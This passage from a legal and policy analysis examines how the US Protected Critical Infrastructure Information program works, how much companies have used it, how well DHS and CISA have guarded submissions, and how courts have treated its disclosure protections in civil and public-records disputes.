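In April 2016, after the rule had been in operation for ten years, the Department of Homeland Security asked for comments on revising all of it. The amendments of December 2022 were much narrower. CISA called them "non-substantive" in the Federal Register and skipped public comment for that reason. Most of them replaced outdated office names and legal citations, or clarified that deadlines run in calendar days. One corrected an "and" that seemed to require both an electronic and a paper express statement for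 an electronic submission, when the program needed only one.

CISA also introduced a small error into the definition of PCII, which now refers to a nonexistent paragraph (h) of section 29.6. The 2006 text referred to paragraph (f), which covers information that DHS protects by category. A court would probably disregard the mistake. A company that submits information in December 2026 is essentially using the 2006 procedure.

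### What the company sends

The current text, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information* (2006), requires two statements with a submission. The express statement claims protection, and the Act itself requires it. The certification statement identifies the company, gives contact details and certifies that the information is not customarily public. Someone authorized to act for the company must sign it. Commenters pointed out that the Act doesn't mention a certification, but DHS kept it because the Program Office needs to know whom it is dealing with.

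The owner of the information or its authorized representative can submit it, according to CISA's *Submit Critical Infrastructure Information (CII) for Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) Protection*. CISA also accepts submissions from industry associations for their members, and from individuals who can offer an analysis of a piece of infrastructure, but not from federal agencies. In 2006 DHS declined to set rules on who may sign for a company, because it had no practical way to check.

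A company can submit information by mail or through CISA's website. CISA's *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) Electronic Submissions Application (eSubs) User Guide* (2024) describes the online form, which asks for the infrastructure sector and details of any pending litigation related to the submission. The company can upload up to 100 files totaling one gigabyte, after confirming that none is classified. It must arrange another method with the Program Office for anything larger, such as an audit with long server logs. A government employee can also complete the form as the company's "sponsor", but must upload the company's signed statements.

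A company that has no time to write during an intrusion can telephone the Program Office, say that it expects protection under the Act, and follow up with a written express statement and a document recording what it said. The interim rule allowed 15 days for the follow-up. After commenters argued that this could be impractical in a crisis, DHS changed the limit to "a reasonable period", which the program manager decides case by case. CISA still asks on its website for the written version within 15 days, and a careful company will meet that deadline. A caller who never follows up will probably lose protection, because information is presumed protected only if it was submitted according to the procedure.

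### From receipt to a decision

Suppose a water company's security assessment reaches the Program Office on March 1. The table shows what happens if the paperwork has a defect and the office eventually refuses to protect the assessment. The rule sets no deadline for the office's decisions, so June 1 and July 15 are invented dates.

| Date | Step | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The office receives the assessment and must treat it as PCII | Immediate |
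| By March 31 | The office acknowledges receipt, assigns a tracking number and reports any defect | 30 days from receipt |
| By April 30 | The company corrects the defect, if the notice reached it on March 31 | 30 days from receiving the notice |
| June 1 | The office makes an initial decision to refuse protection and notifies the company | "As soon as practicable" |
| By July 1 | The company's response reaches the office | 30 days from the date of the notice |
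| July 15 | The office makes its final decision | None |
| By August 14 | The office returns the assessment, or destroys it if return is impractical | 30 days from the final decision |

From March 1, the assessment has all the protections of the Act, although nobody has checked whether it qualifies. At this point the company needs only the express statement, not a complete certification. If the company ignores a notice that something is missing, the office may end the protection or add the missing label itself.

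In 2003 eight commenters asked for a deadline for validation. Some worried that material that did not qualify could otherwise stay secret for a long time. DHS refused then and again in 2006, saying in 2006 that it couldn't predict how many submissions would arrive. A slow review mainly harms members of the public who might be entitled to see the document. It does the company little harm because its information is already protected. Validation does give the company a further advantage on the question of its good faith if somebody sues.

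After an initial refusal, the company can explain why its information qualifies or withdraw the submission. It can also choose whether the office returns the document, destroys it, or keeps it without protection. If the company doesn't reply, the refusal becomes final and the office returns the document. The office doesn't have to give reasons for a refusal, so a company might have to argue its case without knowing the objection. The company also can't appeal. The Department of Homeland Security argued in 2004 that appeals would keep unqualified information under protection for longer.

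Protection lasts until the final decision, but the office then has up to 30 days to return the document. If someone filed a FOIA request during that time, the company would apparently have to rely on Exemption 4 or another ordinary exemption. A company that expects to lose can avoid this risk by withdrawing its submission before the decision becomes final.

### Protection by category

Under the rule, the program manager may make a categorical inclusion, which declares in advance that a whole type of information is protected. Information in that category counts as validated as soon as the Program Office or a designee receives it, if the company includes the express statement. Designees can then mark the documents themselves, but they must still send them to the office.

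DHS added this power in 2006 after a commenter asked for one decision on each class of record instead of a new decision on every submission. CISA now uses it for partnerships in which another federal agency collects information for the program. *Using & Disseminating PCII*, DHS guidance from 2016, describes how the Department of Defense uses PCII protections for information about the defense industry and how the Department of Health and Human Services uses them for information about weaknesses in public health infrastructure.

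A category removes most of a company's uncertainty about whether an official will accept a particular document. The manager presumably can't use one to protect information that falls outside the Act. But if the Act's coverage of a type of information is debatable, declaring a category would settle the Program Office's position before any company had to risk a submission.

### Marking documents and sharing them within government

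After validation, the office marks the whole document as PCII and adds a warning that unauthorized release may lead to criminal and administrative penalties. Several commenters wanted companies to identify the sensitive passages so that the rest could be public, but DHS thought this might discourage full disclosure. The final rule also protects any material reasonably necessary to explain the information or put it in context. An official who wants to use a harmless fact from a marked report can take it from another source or remove everything that could be traced to the company.

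The program manager and designees may share PCII with federal employees for the purposes of the Act, such as securing infrastructure, analyzing threats and preparing warnings. Each agency that works with PCII must appoint an officer to oversee how its staff use and store it. CISA runs background checks "to the extent practicable" and can waive them when time is short. Under the 2016 guidance, someone without the usual training could read PCII in an emergency after looking at the cover sheet and informally agreeing to follow the rules and take the training within 30 days.

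Four commenters asked DHS to involve companies in its sharing decisions. DHS refused because it has to consider the interests of the country as a whole, but it offered to discuss restrictions with companies before they submit anything. A company that doesn't want a particular regulator to read its audit should therefore say so before submitting it.

Government contractors may also receive PCII if the program manager or an agency's PCII officer certifies that they are doing work for the purposes of the Act. Each contractor employee who handles PCII must sign a nondisclosure agreement, and the contractor must accept the program's requirements by contract "whenever and to whatever extent possible". The contractor needs written approval to pass the information to anyone who isn't already authorized.

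Before receiving protected information, state and local governments normally have to sign an arrangement with the program manager. In it, they agree to use every available legal defense against disclosure under their own public-records laws and to treat leaks by their employees as a criminal or disciplinary matter. DHS relies on these arrangements because the Act's criminal penalty covers only federal officers and employees, and the department admitted in 2006 that it had no authority to extend the penalty to others.

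The storage rules are fairly loose. In 2004 DHS expected a locked drawer and an ordinary office shredder to suffice. The current rule requires a "secure environment" for documents that nobody is holding and leaves the details to the program manager. Computer systems that contain PCII must meet federal information-security standards. Two commenters on the interim rule asked DHS to require encryption for sending PCII, but DHS replied in 2006 that encryption would not always be practical. These precautions may suit a water company's assessment better than a document that a foreign intelligence service is looking for. If a document leaks, officials must tell the company that submitted it, unless doing so could hamper an investigation or harm law enforcement, national security or homeland security.

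### Public warnings

Officials may use PCII to write warnings for particular companies, whole industries or the public. They don't need the submitting company's consent, and consulting it is optional. Both the Act and the rule require them to take appropriate steps to conceal the source and any business-sensitive information. The Act, as codified, refers to warnings about "potential threats to critical infrastructure". DHS added vulnerabilities in its rule, so a warning can describe the weakness as well as the attacker.

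The source is harder to conceal when few companies could have supplied the information. Under the 2016 guidance, officials could generally disclose that submissions existed for a certain region or industry, but not if a reader could easily work out who sent them, as when a county has only one electric utility. The same problem would arise if a warning described a kind of system that only a handful of companies in an industry own.

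### When protection ends

After validation, protection can end only if the company asks in writing to give it up or the Program Office finds that the information was customarily public when the company submitted it. The interim rule also allowed protection to end if the information was publicly available through legal means or if federal law required the company to submit it to DHS. DHS deleted those two grounds in 2006.

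The government's copy of the water company's assessment remains PCII even if a newspaper prints the assessment a year after its submission. If DHS later makes such assessments compulsory, it can demand a new copy but must keep protecting the old one. DHS also rejected proposals for regular reviews of old material, so an assessment of pumps that the company scrapped years ago can stay protected indefinitely.

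The remaining ground for losing protection, that the information is in the public domain, is narrow. DHS defined such information as "lawfully, properly, and regularly disclosed generally or broadly to the public", and added that information about the security of a system, facility or operation is not in the public domain. Read literally, this means that a description of a company's defenses never loses protection on this ground, even if the company had already published it. DHS more likely meant that companies don't usually publish such descriptions.

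### Where the rule is more generous than the Act

The Act bars direct use of a submission in civil suits only if the company submitted it in good faith. DHS defined good faith without mentioning motive, although the obvious reading of the Act is that motive matters and that a judge could refuse protection to a company that sent its files to DHS to keep them from a plaintiff. Under DHS's definition, any submission that "could reasonably be defined as" critical infrastructure information is in good faith, and validation or categorical inclusion proves this "conclusively". The online form asks about pending litigation, but the rule doesn't make litigation a ground for refusal. This would protect much of the "document dump" that the Justice Department feared in 2002, provided that the documents concerned the security of infrastructure.

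DHS also narrowed an exclusion in the Act's definition of "voluntary". The Act excludes information from regulatory, licensing and permitting matters without specifying an agency, but the rule excludes only information that the company previously submitted to DHS in such a matter. A pipeline company that gave a risk study to another regulator to obtain a permit can therefore send the same study to DHS and receive protection for DHS's copy.

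In support of this reading, DHS argued that the Act uses "voluntary" only for submissions to DHS, which is true and gives the reading some support. DHS also argued that it had no way to find out what every federal, state and local body had ever received, but it could have asked the company. The interim rule had made companies disclose whether a federal agency required the information, and DHS dropped that requirement in the same document in which it made this argument.

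It also treated information as voluntarily submitted when a company provided it to support an application for a federal benefit, such as a DHS security grant. The Senate compromise of 2002 would have excluded such applications.

DHS rejected the interpretation that companies feared most, under which the Act's vague phrase "other informational purpose" could include regulation. Under the current rule, nobody may use PCII "directly or indirectly, for any collateral regulatory purpose", but another provision allows such use if both the company and the program manager consent in writing. Some commenters doubted that an official who also inspects workplaces could forget what a submission had revealed. DHS promised only to consider this when choosing who would see submissions.

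The word "collateral" may leave a gap in the protection. The interim rule had forbidden agencies to use the information "for regulatory purposes" of any kind without consent, but the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) added "collateral" in 2006. Its examples were workplace safety and environmental law, which have little to do with protecting infrastructure from attack. An agency that regulates security could argue that its work is among the Act's purposes and not collateral to them. DHS rejected that idea in its 2016 guidance, which bars any use of PCII for regulation or rule-making, but guidance is easier to change than a rule.

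DHS's most ambitious reading of the Act covers the company's own files. Under the Act's wording, a plaintiff could apparently still demand the original audit from the company. But DHS defined direct use to include any use of "drafts or copies of PCII retained by the submitter", as evidence at trial or in discovery. It reasoned in the Federal Register that companies would not share their weaknesses if doing so left the same documents open to discovery. DHS also applied the bar on direct use to civil cases in which the government is a party, so an agency suing for penalties couldn't demand the company's copy either.

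Even on this reading, the rules do not bar use of the underlying facts. DHS acknowledged that facts that exist independently and that a plaintiff obtains from another source "can present a different question". An engineer who noticed a faulty valve before anyone wrote the assessment could probably still testify about the valve. But the plaintiff would lose the company's written analysis of how serious the fault was, which may be the best evidence that the company knew about it.

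CISA's website casts doubt on this protection by telling companies that the program protects the government's copy but not the one the submitter keeps. CISA may be referring only to the handling rules, because the next sentence says that companies may use their own copy as they see fit. The 2016 guidance made the same point about handling but added that retained copies were "generally" not available in civil litigation. The current page doesn't include that assurance, and a plaintiff's lawyer would certainly quote the page to a judge. A company that sends an audit to CISA should therefore be prepared for the possibility that a court will order it to produce the original, despite the rule.

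## How much the program has been used since 2004 and what has limited it

Steinzor thought in 2003 that companies might rarely use the CII Act, and for two years they rarely did. The PCII Program Office opened in February 2004. According to Route Fifty's *Response slow to DHS protected info sharing* (2004), the office's manager, Frederick Herr, said in May that the slow start was not necessarily bad news because it gave his staff time to test their procedures. They had worried that industry would send them too many documents on the first day.

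By July, according to FCW's *Pondering private infrastructure data* (2004), Herr had concluded that companies do not volunteer information just because an office exists to receive it. Every submission so far had answered a request for specific information. Companies also had to mail their submissions because the office had not decided what counted as an electronic signature.

DHS released the next figures only because OMB Watch requested them under FOIA and then sued. OMB Watch's *DHS Finally Speaks on CII* (2005) noted that most submissions seemed to be a few pages long, though at least one had more than 300. DHS treated much of its correspondence with submitters as protected, so outsiders learned little beyond the totals.

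### The audit of 2006

Several members of Congress, including Tom Davis and Robert Bennett, who had each sponsored a forerunner of the CII Act, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) how DHS was carrying out the Act. GAO's *Information Sharing*, published in April 2006, is still the most detailed public account of the program's use. Between May 2005 and February 2006, the auditors compared the Act's requirements with what DHS had done and observed how the PCII office stored submissions. They also interviewed officials, agencies that had used PCII, and industry groups such as the American Chemistry Council. These interviews can show why companies held back, but not which reason mattered most.

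The office had trained about 750 people to handle PCII, roughly 650 of them within DHS. It had accredited only two outside bodies to receive and store the information: the state of Maryland and the Food and Drug Administration's food safety center. DHS had not yet used PCII to issue any alerts, advisories or warnings. It had tried to attract interest with over 2,300 fact sheets and about 4,000 brochures, more than 20 for each submission it received.

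The next public figure for submissions appeared in ASIS International's *Sharing Critical Info with DHS Gets Easier* (2006). Laura Kimberly, the program's new manager, said submissions had risen tenfold and now numbered in the thousands.

| Date | Received | Protected | Rejected | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2004 | 6 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| July 2004 | 19 | Up to 12 | 6 | 1 under review |
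| February 2005 (date published) | 29 | 22 | 7 | None |
| January 2006 | 289 | 266 | 14 | 8 pending, 1 withdrawn |
| August 2006 | "Thousands" | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

By January 2006 the office had decided on 280 submissions and protected 266 of them, or 95%. If the figures from OMB Watch and GAO are comparable, the rate rose from 76% for the first 29 submissions to about 97% for those decided afterwards. Companies may have learned what the office wanted, or the office may have become easier to satisfy.

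A company that sent in a conventional vulnerability assessment with the right paperwork could therefore expect the office to protect it. Some rejections were only for paperwork problems, such as a missing express statement. But the rate doesn't include companies that asked a lawyer and decided not to submit. It is also weak evidence of how the office would treat unfamiliar kinds of information, because the validated material came from established sectors such as energy, banking, food and chemicals. An official's decision to protect a document also doesn't show that a judge would agree.

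The small numbers also show that hardly any companies had tried to use the Act to hide their files, at least up to January 2006. Critics had feared that companies would do so on a large scale.

### Why companies held back

The auditors' first explanation was that DHS had not told companies what information it needed. The program manager agreed that companies wouldn't know what to send until federal agencies had decided what they needed. The same problem had come up in 2001, before the Act existed. At the time of the audit, DHS was struggling even to list the country's critical infrastructure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), its database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and DHS's inspector general found petting zoos and water parks in it.

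DHS also had not decided how to use the information. One official told GAO that deciding would be difficult until companies submitted more, while a chemical industry representative said that companies would submit more if they knew how DHS would use it. DHS's intelligence analysts did not find PCII essential, because it described weaknesses and they worked on immediate threats. The analysts' view is discouraging for the AI company in the opening section, which wants someone to compare its weaknesses with what the government knows about attackers.

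Companies also disliked having no control over which federal employees would see their submissions. The office was considering letting them name acceptable and unacceptable recipients in advance, but the final rule later that year left the decision with DHS.

Companies could submit information only to DHS, even if they had worked with another agency for years. The Defense Department, for example, couldn't accept a report from a defense contractor and forward it for protection. The program manager thought it was too early to change this, because one careless agency could destroy the trust the office was trying to build.

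No court had yet ruled on the Act, and program officials expected many companies to hesitate until one upheld its protections. Because the criminal penalty for leaks covered only federal employees, a contractor who mishandled PCII could lose the contract but not go to prison. Maryland and California had agreed to use their own laws against violators.

Finally, companies couldn't see what they would get in return. They hoped for better analysis of threats, faster help from emergency services and, for small firms, vulnerability studies they couldn't afford themselves. GAO had found in 2005 that organizations that shared information with DHS did not consistently get anything useful back. A council of industry information-sharing centers had said that the benefits were hard to discern, but the risks and costs were "direct and foreseeable".

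GAO recommended that DHS set a deadline for the overdue final rule and tell companies what it needed and why. It also asked DHS to consider giving submitters more control and accepting submissions through other agencies. DHS agreed with the findings. The September 2006 rule largely dealt with the complaint about other agencies by creating designees, but the penalties have not changed.

The timing of the 2006 increase suggests that legal worries were not the main obstacle to submissions overall. Kimberly reported thousands of submissions in August, before DHS published the more generous final rule, so most of the growth came under the stricter interim rule. Yet she told ASIS International that the program's chief challenge was persuading companies to volunteer information, and that they "want to know what is in it for them". Submissions could have grown despite this reluctance if much of the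 new material came from the government's own requests and visits, but she gave no breakdown.

### Cases in which the protection worked

GAO described two cases in which the Act seems to have brought the government information it would not otherwise have had. In one, the office passed a submission to DHS's National Cyber Security Division, which was investigating a cyber incident. Officials there said the information was important and that the infrastructure's owners would not have provided it without the Act's protections.

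The other was about dams. State officials told the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) that they had relevant information but wouldn't share it unless it could be protected. FEMA asked the state to submit it to the Program Office and sent its own staff for PCII training. The information helped FEMA develop general advice on dam security, which it presented at a workshop.

Both accounts come from the officials who received the information rather than from those who supplied it, so they are weaker evidence about motives than they look. The dam case is more convincing because the state had set its condition before anyone offered it PCII protection. But the submitter in that case was a government, not a company worried about lawsuits.

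James Conrad, a lawyer for the American Chemistry Council, told ASIS International that during a DHS review of chemical plants in New York, federal officials could collect protected information on the spot and bring it to the state. Otherwise, the companies would first have had to send it to Washington for clearance.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which an AI company worried about foreign spies might most want to consult, tried the program once. In February 2005 it became the first agency outside DHS to receive PCII, again for research into a cyber incident. An NSA official told the auditors that the information had some value but had not affected the agency's conclusions or led to a warning. The agency considered the case isolated and saw no reason to set up an accredited program. FEMA had no plans for one either, because it didn't know how it would use PCII.

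### What companies volunteer and what DHS collects

A company can decide on its own to send DHS an audit, or it can let DHS assess its site and agree to have the results treated as PCII. Both count as voluntary under the Act, but in the second case the government has chosen the questions and already knows how it wants to use the answers, and the company may get a free assessment.

DHS turned to this second route early. By July 2004, the office had authorized DHS's physical security staff to validate information they collected on site visits, FCW reported. The 2006 rule then expressly allowed companies to submit information through DHS field representatives, according to the Federal Register. By 2016, DHS's *Using & Disseminating PCII* called PCII a key component of the department's vulnerability assessments, including its security surveys and site visits. Several of the department's risk-assessment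 tools also used PCII, as did the office that handled information about cyberattacks. DHS's *How to Submit Critical Infrastructure Information (CII) For PCII Protection* gives two more examples of systems with built-in PCII protection: the Infrastructure Protection (IP) Gateway, which contains infrastructure data and assessment tools, and a secure portal for the government's computer emergency team.

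These programs probably account for most PCII, but nobody outside the government can check. DHS and CISA do not appear to have published a count of submissions since Kimberly's count in August 2006, or ever to have published a separate count of the submissions that companies initiated. The Act, unlike the Senate compromise, does not require a report on its use.

DHS's *Updates to Protected Critical Infrastructure Information Program* (2016) said that owners and operators in all 16 critical infrastructure sectors had made submissions, which would be true even if there had been only 16 submissions. DHS also said that the program had no automated way to collect statistics on submissions, and asked whether it should build one to show how often companies submitted information and of what kind. Companies couldn't obtain an audit of who had looked at their submissions, so the old complaint about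 control still applied.

Later documents show that the program is active, but not how much it is used. In June 2024 CISA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* estimated 700 registrations a year for the Gateway and the PCII management system. These registrations come from people who want to use the systems, many of them in state and local government, not from companies submitting information. CISA's *PCII Program Outreach Products Catalog* (2025) lists a submission form revised in March 2025 and a cover sheet from June 2025, but no annual report or statistics. The procedures manual dates from April 2009.

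Even a recent total would be hard to interpret, because the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (described in a later section) has given companies another protected way to report technical signs of cyberattacks. A fall in cyber submissions to the PCII program might only mean that companies preferred the other route.

### How well DHS has guarded the information

Companies told GAO in 2006 that they feared DHS would not protect their information adequately. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Planning, Management, and Systems Issues Hinder DHS' Efforts To Protect Cyberspace* (2011) gave some grounds for that fear. It examined two systems that held PCII. One, at Argonne National Laboratory, stored information including the results of site visits. The other, the Automated Critical Asset Management System, helped state and local officials keep records of important sites and their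 weaknesses.

The inspectors judged the controls on the Argonne database effective overall, but 20 of the 23 training certificates they checked there were out of date. For the other system, DHS couldn't show that any of the 33 local administrators with access to its PCII database had ever taken the required training. DHS policy required the department to deactivate accounts that had been idle for more than 45 days, but 4,005 of the system's 4,807 active accounts had been idle for longer than that. Four of the idle accounts had unrestricted administrative access.

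The invented AI company also found a forgotten account with too much access on its own servers. The inspectors did not report that anyone had exploited the DHS accounts, and DHS staff had begun to fix the problems before the report came out. But the people who ran the DHS servers had clearly not been following the strict rules on who could see PCII.

In January 2024 intruders broke into CISA's systems through a product made by Ivanti, which sells software for managing security and remote access. CISA confirmed to TechTarget, in *CISA discloses breach of Chemical Security Assessment Tool*, that the intruders had targeted that tool from January 23 to 26. CISA found no evidence that they had copied data out, but said they might have had access to chemical plants' vulnerability assessments and security plans. Companies had supplied those documents under a regulatory program, so the documents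 would not normally have been PCII.

CISA said the intrusion had affected two systems, which it took offline, but declined to name them to The Record. An unnamed source told the outlet that one was the IP Gateway, since renamed the CISA Gateway. According to a CISA fact sheet, the PCII management system sits within the Gateway's security architecture, and CISA shares validated submissions through the Gateway's digital library. If the source was right, the intruders may have been close to PCII.

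The intruders may still not have reached any PCII, because access to one part of a system doesn't guarantee access to the rest. In July 2024, Senator Grassley asked CISA about the reported Gateway breach. He received a reply that August and was still pursuing the matter in March 2025 (Grassley, 2025). CISA does not appear to have publicly confirmed that the intruders entered the Gateway or saw PCII. If a submission leaked, the PCII rules would normally have required officials to tell the company but not the public.

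### The loss of the advisory council and the cuts at CISA

Until March 2025, companies could also discuss threats and weaknesses with officials through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). These discussions could be private because CIPAC was exempt from the usual requirement that federal advisory committees meet in public. Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, abolished it after nearly two decades, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. Industry representatives said that some sectors then stopped discussing certain sensitive issues with the government, according to Smart Cities Dive.

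The PCII program survived because Congress had created its protections by statute, whereas DHS had set up CIPAC itself and could end it with a notice. But the program is a poor substitute for a council, because in a discussion among dozens of people it is impractical to claim protection for each remark and confirm the claim in writing. The councils also gave officials a natural place to explain what they needed, and GAO had identified the lack of such explanation as a weakness of the PCII program.

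Around July 1, 2026, CISA announced a replacement for CIPAC, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). The American Hospital Association (2026) described it as a body in which companies and all levels of government will review threats and vulnerabilities and advise DHS. It has four types of council, according to WaterISAC's *(TLP:CLEAR) CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026). The software industry's trade group welcomed it, but Smart Cities Dive reported that it lacks the liability protections that had made companies comfortable with CIPAC. A company that wants legal protection for a sensitive document therefore still has reason to submit it as PCII, even if it also joins a council.

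The Congressional Research Service reported in March 2026 that the administration has also told federal bodies to hand most of the work of managing infrastructure risk to the states. If this happens, more PCII may go to state officials, whom the Act's criminal penalty doesn't cover.

CISA has less capacity to use what companies send. In February 2026, Gottumukkala (2026) warned Congress on CISA's behalf that a prolonged DHS shutdown would delay security assessments and work with companies. The shutdown began three days later and lasted until April 30, according to GovCIO Media's *DHS Budget Targets Cyber Workforce, Counter-Drone Capabilities*.

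The president's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would cut CISA by $386 million and 867 positions, leaving 2,865 employees, according to Cybersecurity Dive. About 300 of those positions were already vacant. The request would close the division that works with outside partners and shrink the program that tests infrastructure companies' defenses by about 60%, which means up to 240 fewer tests a year. Congress doesn't have to accept these figures, and Markwayne Mullin, Noem's successor, has said that DHS plans to rebuild parts of the agency. But if the cuts take effect, CISA will collect less information through its own assessments and have fewer specialists to advise a company that volunteers an audit.

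## What courts have decided since 2006 and what remains untested

Program officials told GAO in 2006 that many companies would wait to submit information until a court upheld the Act's protections. Two early disputes gave those companies little to rely on, because both were about electronic maps that local public bodies wanted to withhold under state public-records laws, and neither involved a private company or a security audit.

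### Brick Township's maps

In 2003 R. Bradley Tombs asked the Brick Township Municipal Utilities Authority in New Jersey for a digital copy of its topographic map data. The utility ran the local water and sewer systems. It had also taken over the township's electronic maps, which track land parcels for property tax, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Utility uses homeland security law to keep data secret* (2005). It offered Tombs paper maps at $5 each but refused to release the database, and he complained to the state's Government Records Council.

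The utility sent the database to DHS in December 2004, while the complaint was pending. Secrecy News' *Homeland Security Secrecy Envelopes Local Digital Data* (2005) described the argument that followed. Tombs pointed out that he had obtained similar maps from other public sources. The utility conceded that parts of the database might be public but said that "the totality of the information" was not. DHS accepted this, and in June 2005 Laura Kimberly, the program manager, validated the whole database as PCII.

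The utility had also asked the state to put the complaint on hold until DHS answered. Judge Masin of the state's Office of Administrative Law agreed, according to Quimbee's *Tombs v. Brick Township Municipal Utilities Authority*, a case summary for law students. This gave DHS an important role in a dispute about New Jersey law. Tombs couldn't contest DHS's decision within the program, and he told the Reporters Committee that he had asked about the appeals process "and there is none".

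The judge later issued an initial decision that took the PCII status into account. In early 2006 the New Jersey Government Records Council met in closed session to get legal advice on modifying that decision and on how the judge had applied the status. Whatever its outcome, the case is weak authority for a company because it began before a state administrative body and concerned a public agency's duty to release its own records.

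### Santa Clara County's basemap

The other dispute produced a published appellate opinion. In June 2006 the California First Amendment Coalition asked Santa Clara County for its "basemap", a computer map that combines land parcels, streets, buildings, aerial photographs and the assessor's property records. The county was selling this data, and the coalition estimated that the parcel information alone would cost about $250,000. The county refused, and the coalition sued in October.

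The county then asked DHS to protect the basemap. The trial judge noted that it had done so only after the coalition sued, according to the First Amendment Coalition's *CFAC v. Santa Clara County*. After losing at trial in May 2007, the county told the Court of Appeal that DHS had validated the basemap as PCII and that federal law therefore prohibited its release. It relied mainly on a sentence in the PCII rule that exempts PCII from "any State or local law requiring disclosure of records or information", which it argued overrode California's public-records law.

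In *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court of Santa Clara County*, Justice McAdams (2009), writing for a unanimous panel of three, rejected the county's argument that the CII Act barred release of its basemap. He did not decide whether the Act overrides state law, because he held that it did not apply to the county's copy. The Act's ban on release under state law covers information "if provided to a State or local government", and the county had given the basemap to DHS, not received it from DHS.

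McAdams knew of no earlier case interpreting this provision, so he looked to the PCII rule for support. He acknowledged that the sentence the county relied on does not distinguish between those who submit information and those who receive it. But he found the distinction throughout the rest of the rule, which repeatedly regulates governments "receiving" PCII. He also noted that recipients may use PCII only for narrow purposes such as protecting infrastructure. If the basemap were PCII in the county's own hands, those limits would bind the county too, and it could hardly keep using the map for everyday work such as assessing property.

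Suppose one county sends DHS a study of its dam and DHS shares it with a neighboring county. Under McAdams's reading, the neighbor must refuse a public-records request for the study, while the first county must answer the same request under ordinary state law. Santa Clara called this distinction artificial, and the federal protection does seem rather pointless if anyone can get the study from the first county. But Santa Clara's reading would have let any public body put a record beyond the reach of state law by sending DHS a copy.

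The county also lost under state law. It claimed that terrorists could use the basemap to find weak points in the pipelines that carry water from the Hetch Hetchy reservoir. A mapping expert testified for the coalition that the map showed only the strips of land above the buried pipes, and that their locations were available elsewhere. The county had also sold the basemap to 18 buyers, three of them private, which made its fears harder to believe. The trial judge had asked why the assessed value of a house in San Jose should be "cloaked with the protection of CII/PCII" because the county had submitted it. The Wisconsin State Cartographer's Office's *Santa Clara County Releases Its Geodata* (2009) reported that the county had released its data by September.

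A private company's files are not open to public-records requests, so the ruling doesn't directly affect an AI developer, but its reasoning could affect one in a civil suit. McAdams wrote that "in the hands of the submitter, the nature of the information remains unchanged", and a plaintiff who wants a company's original audit will quote that line. Anthropic and OpenAI are both headquartered in California, where trial courts must follow the decision. The company can reply that McAdams was interpreting the clause on state records laws, and that the clause on civil suits doesn't contain the words "if provided to".

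### A record with almost no tests

The Department of Homeland Security reported on its web page *PCII Protections from Disclosure*, last updated in October 2016, that nobody had successfully challenged the protections in court. Some state courts had discussed them "as a secondary issue", it said, but none had overturned them.

This is accurate but less reassuring than it sounds. In Santa Clara, the county argued first that the Act barred disclosure of a map that DHS had validated, but the court ordered its release. The protections survived only in the sense that the court found them irrelevant. DHS did not cite a case in which a court had enforced them against a plaintiff or a regulator, which is what cautious companies were waiting for in 2006.

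Such cases would be rare for several reasons. Few companies were using the program when GAO counted, and the Act keeps their identities secret, so a plaintiff may not know that a submission exists. Most civil suits settle. When a judge does rule on a demand for documents, the losing side usually can't appeal until the case is over, and many of these rulings are short orders that set no precedent. Because so few plaintiffs have tried to get around the protections, the long record without defeats is little evidence that the protections are strong. It is nearly what one would expect even if they were weak.

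### What "used directly" rules out

The Act prevents anyone from using a good-faith submission "directly" in a civil action without the company's consent. Official summaries don't always include the word "directly". In its current FAQ, CISA writes in one place that the program protects PCII from "use in civil litigation" and in another that PCII is "not used directly" in such litigation. The difference matters to a plaintiff who has seen a submission, perhaps because a congressional committee published it or an official sent it to the wrong address.

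| What the plaintiff does with the submission | Likely result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shows it to the jury | Barred | This is direct use on any reading |
| Reads from it while questioning an engineer under oath before trial | Barred | The rule extends direct use to discovery |
| Quotes it in the complaint that starts the suit | Probably barred | The Act covers any direct use in a civil action, although the rule mentions only evidence and discovery |
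| Uses it to work out which company records to demand | Uncertain | The submission guides the demand but doesn't appear in it |
| Finds a former employee named in it, who testifies from memory | Probably allowed | The testimony is separate evidence |

The main dispute concerns the last two rows of the table. The plaintiff's best argument is that Congress chose the word "directly", whereas an earlier House bill, the Act's limit on federal officials and DHS's own ban on regulatory use are all broader. The Code of Federal Regulations' definition of direct use in civil suits refers to use "as evidence at trial or in any pretrial or other discovery". A lawyer who reads a submission and then telephones a former employee has not yet used it in either way.

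The company would answer that this makes the protection nearly useless, because a competent lawyer needs little more than a leaked audit that names the forgotten account and the engineer who found it. A judge who agreed might treat a document demand copied item by item from the submission as direct use in discovery. Testimony from a witness's own memory would be harder to classify as direct use.

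Government plaintiffs have less freedom than private ones, because the Act's separate limits on officials would probably stop an agency from using a submission as a lead in a suit for penalties. Only the clause on civil suits binds private plaintiffs, but they are the least likely to see a submission.

### Whether a plaintiff can get the company's own copy

A plaintiff is more likely to ask the company for its audit than to find a leaked copy. The plaintiff would rely on section 673(c) of the Act, which preserves the right to obtain the same information "in a manner not covered by subsection (a)". The company would rely on DHS's rule, which treats discovery of retained copies as direct use.

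The rule can be reconciled with the Act, though with some strain. If discovery of a retained copy is a direct use, then it is a way of obtaining information that subsection (a) covers, and section 673(c) doesn't preserve it. Section 673(c) would still preserve access to an inspector's observations, a customer's records and anything already public. But this reasoning assumes that asking a company for its own document counts as directly using what DHS received, which is the point in dispute.

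For an ordinary audit, the plaintiff has the stronger argument. Courts narrowly interpret laws that shield evidence, as the Supreme Court did with the road-safety reports in *Pierce County v. Guillen*. Congress wrote in that statute that the reports were not "subject to discovery". It used the same words in a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents to CISA, but not in the CII Act. The 2022 law protects the report and any record created solely to prepare it, but leaves the company's other records open to discovery. DHS's reading of the CII Act has no such limit, so a company could keep a ten-year-old audit from a plaintiff by uploading it the day after an accident.

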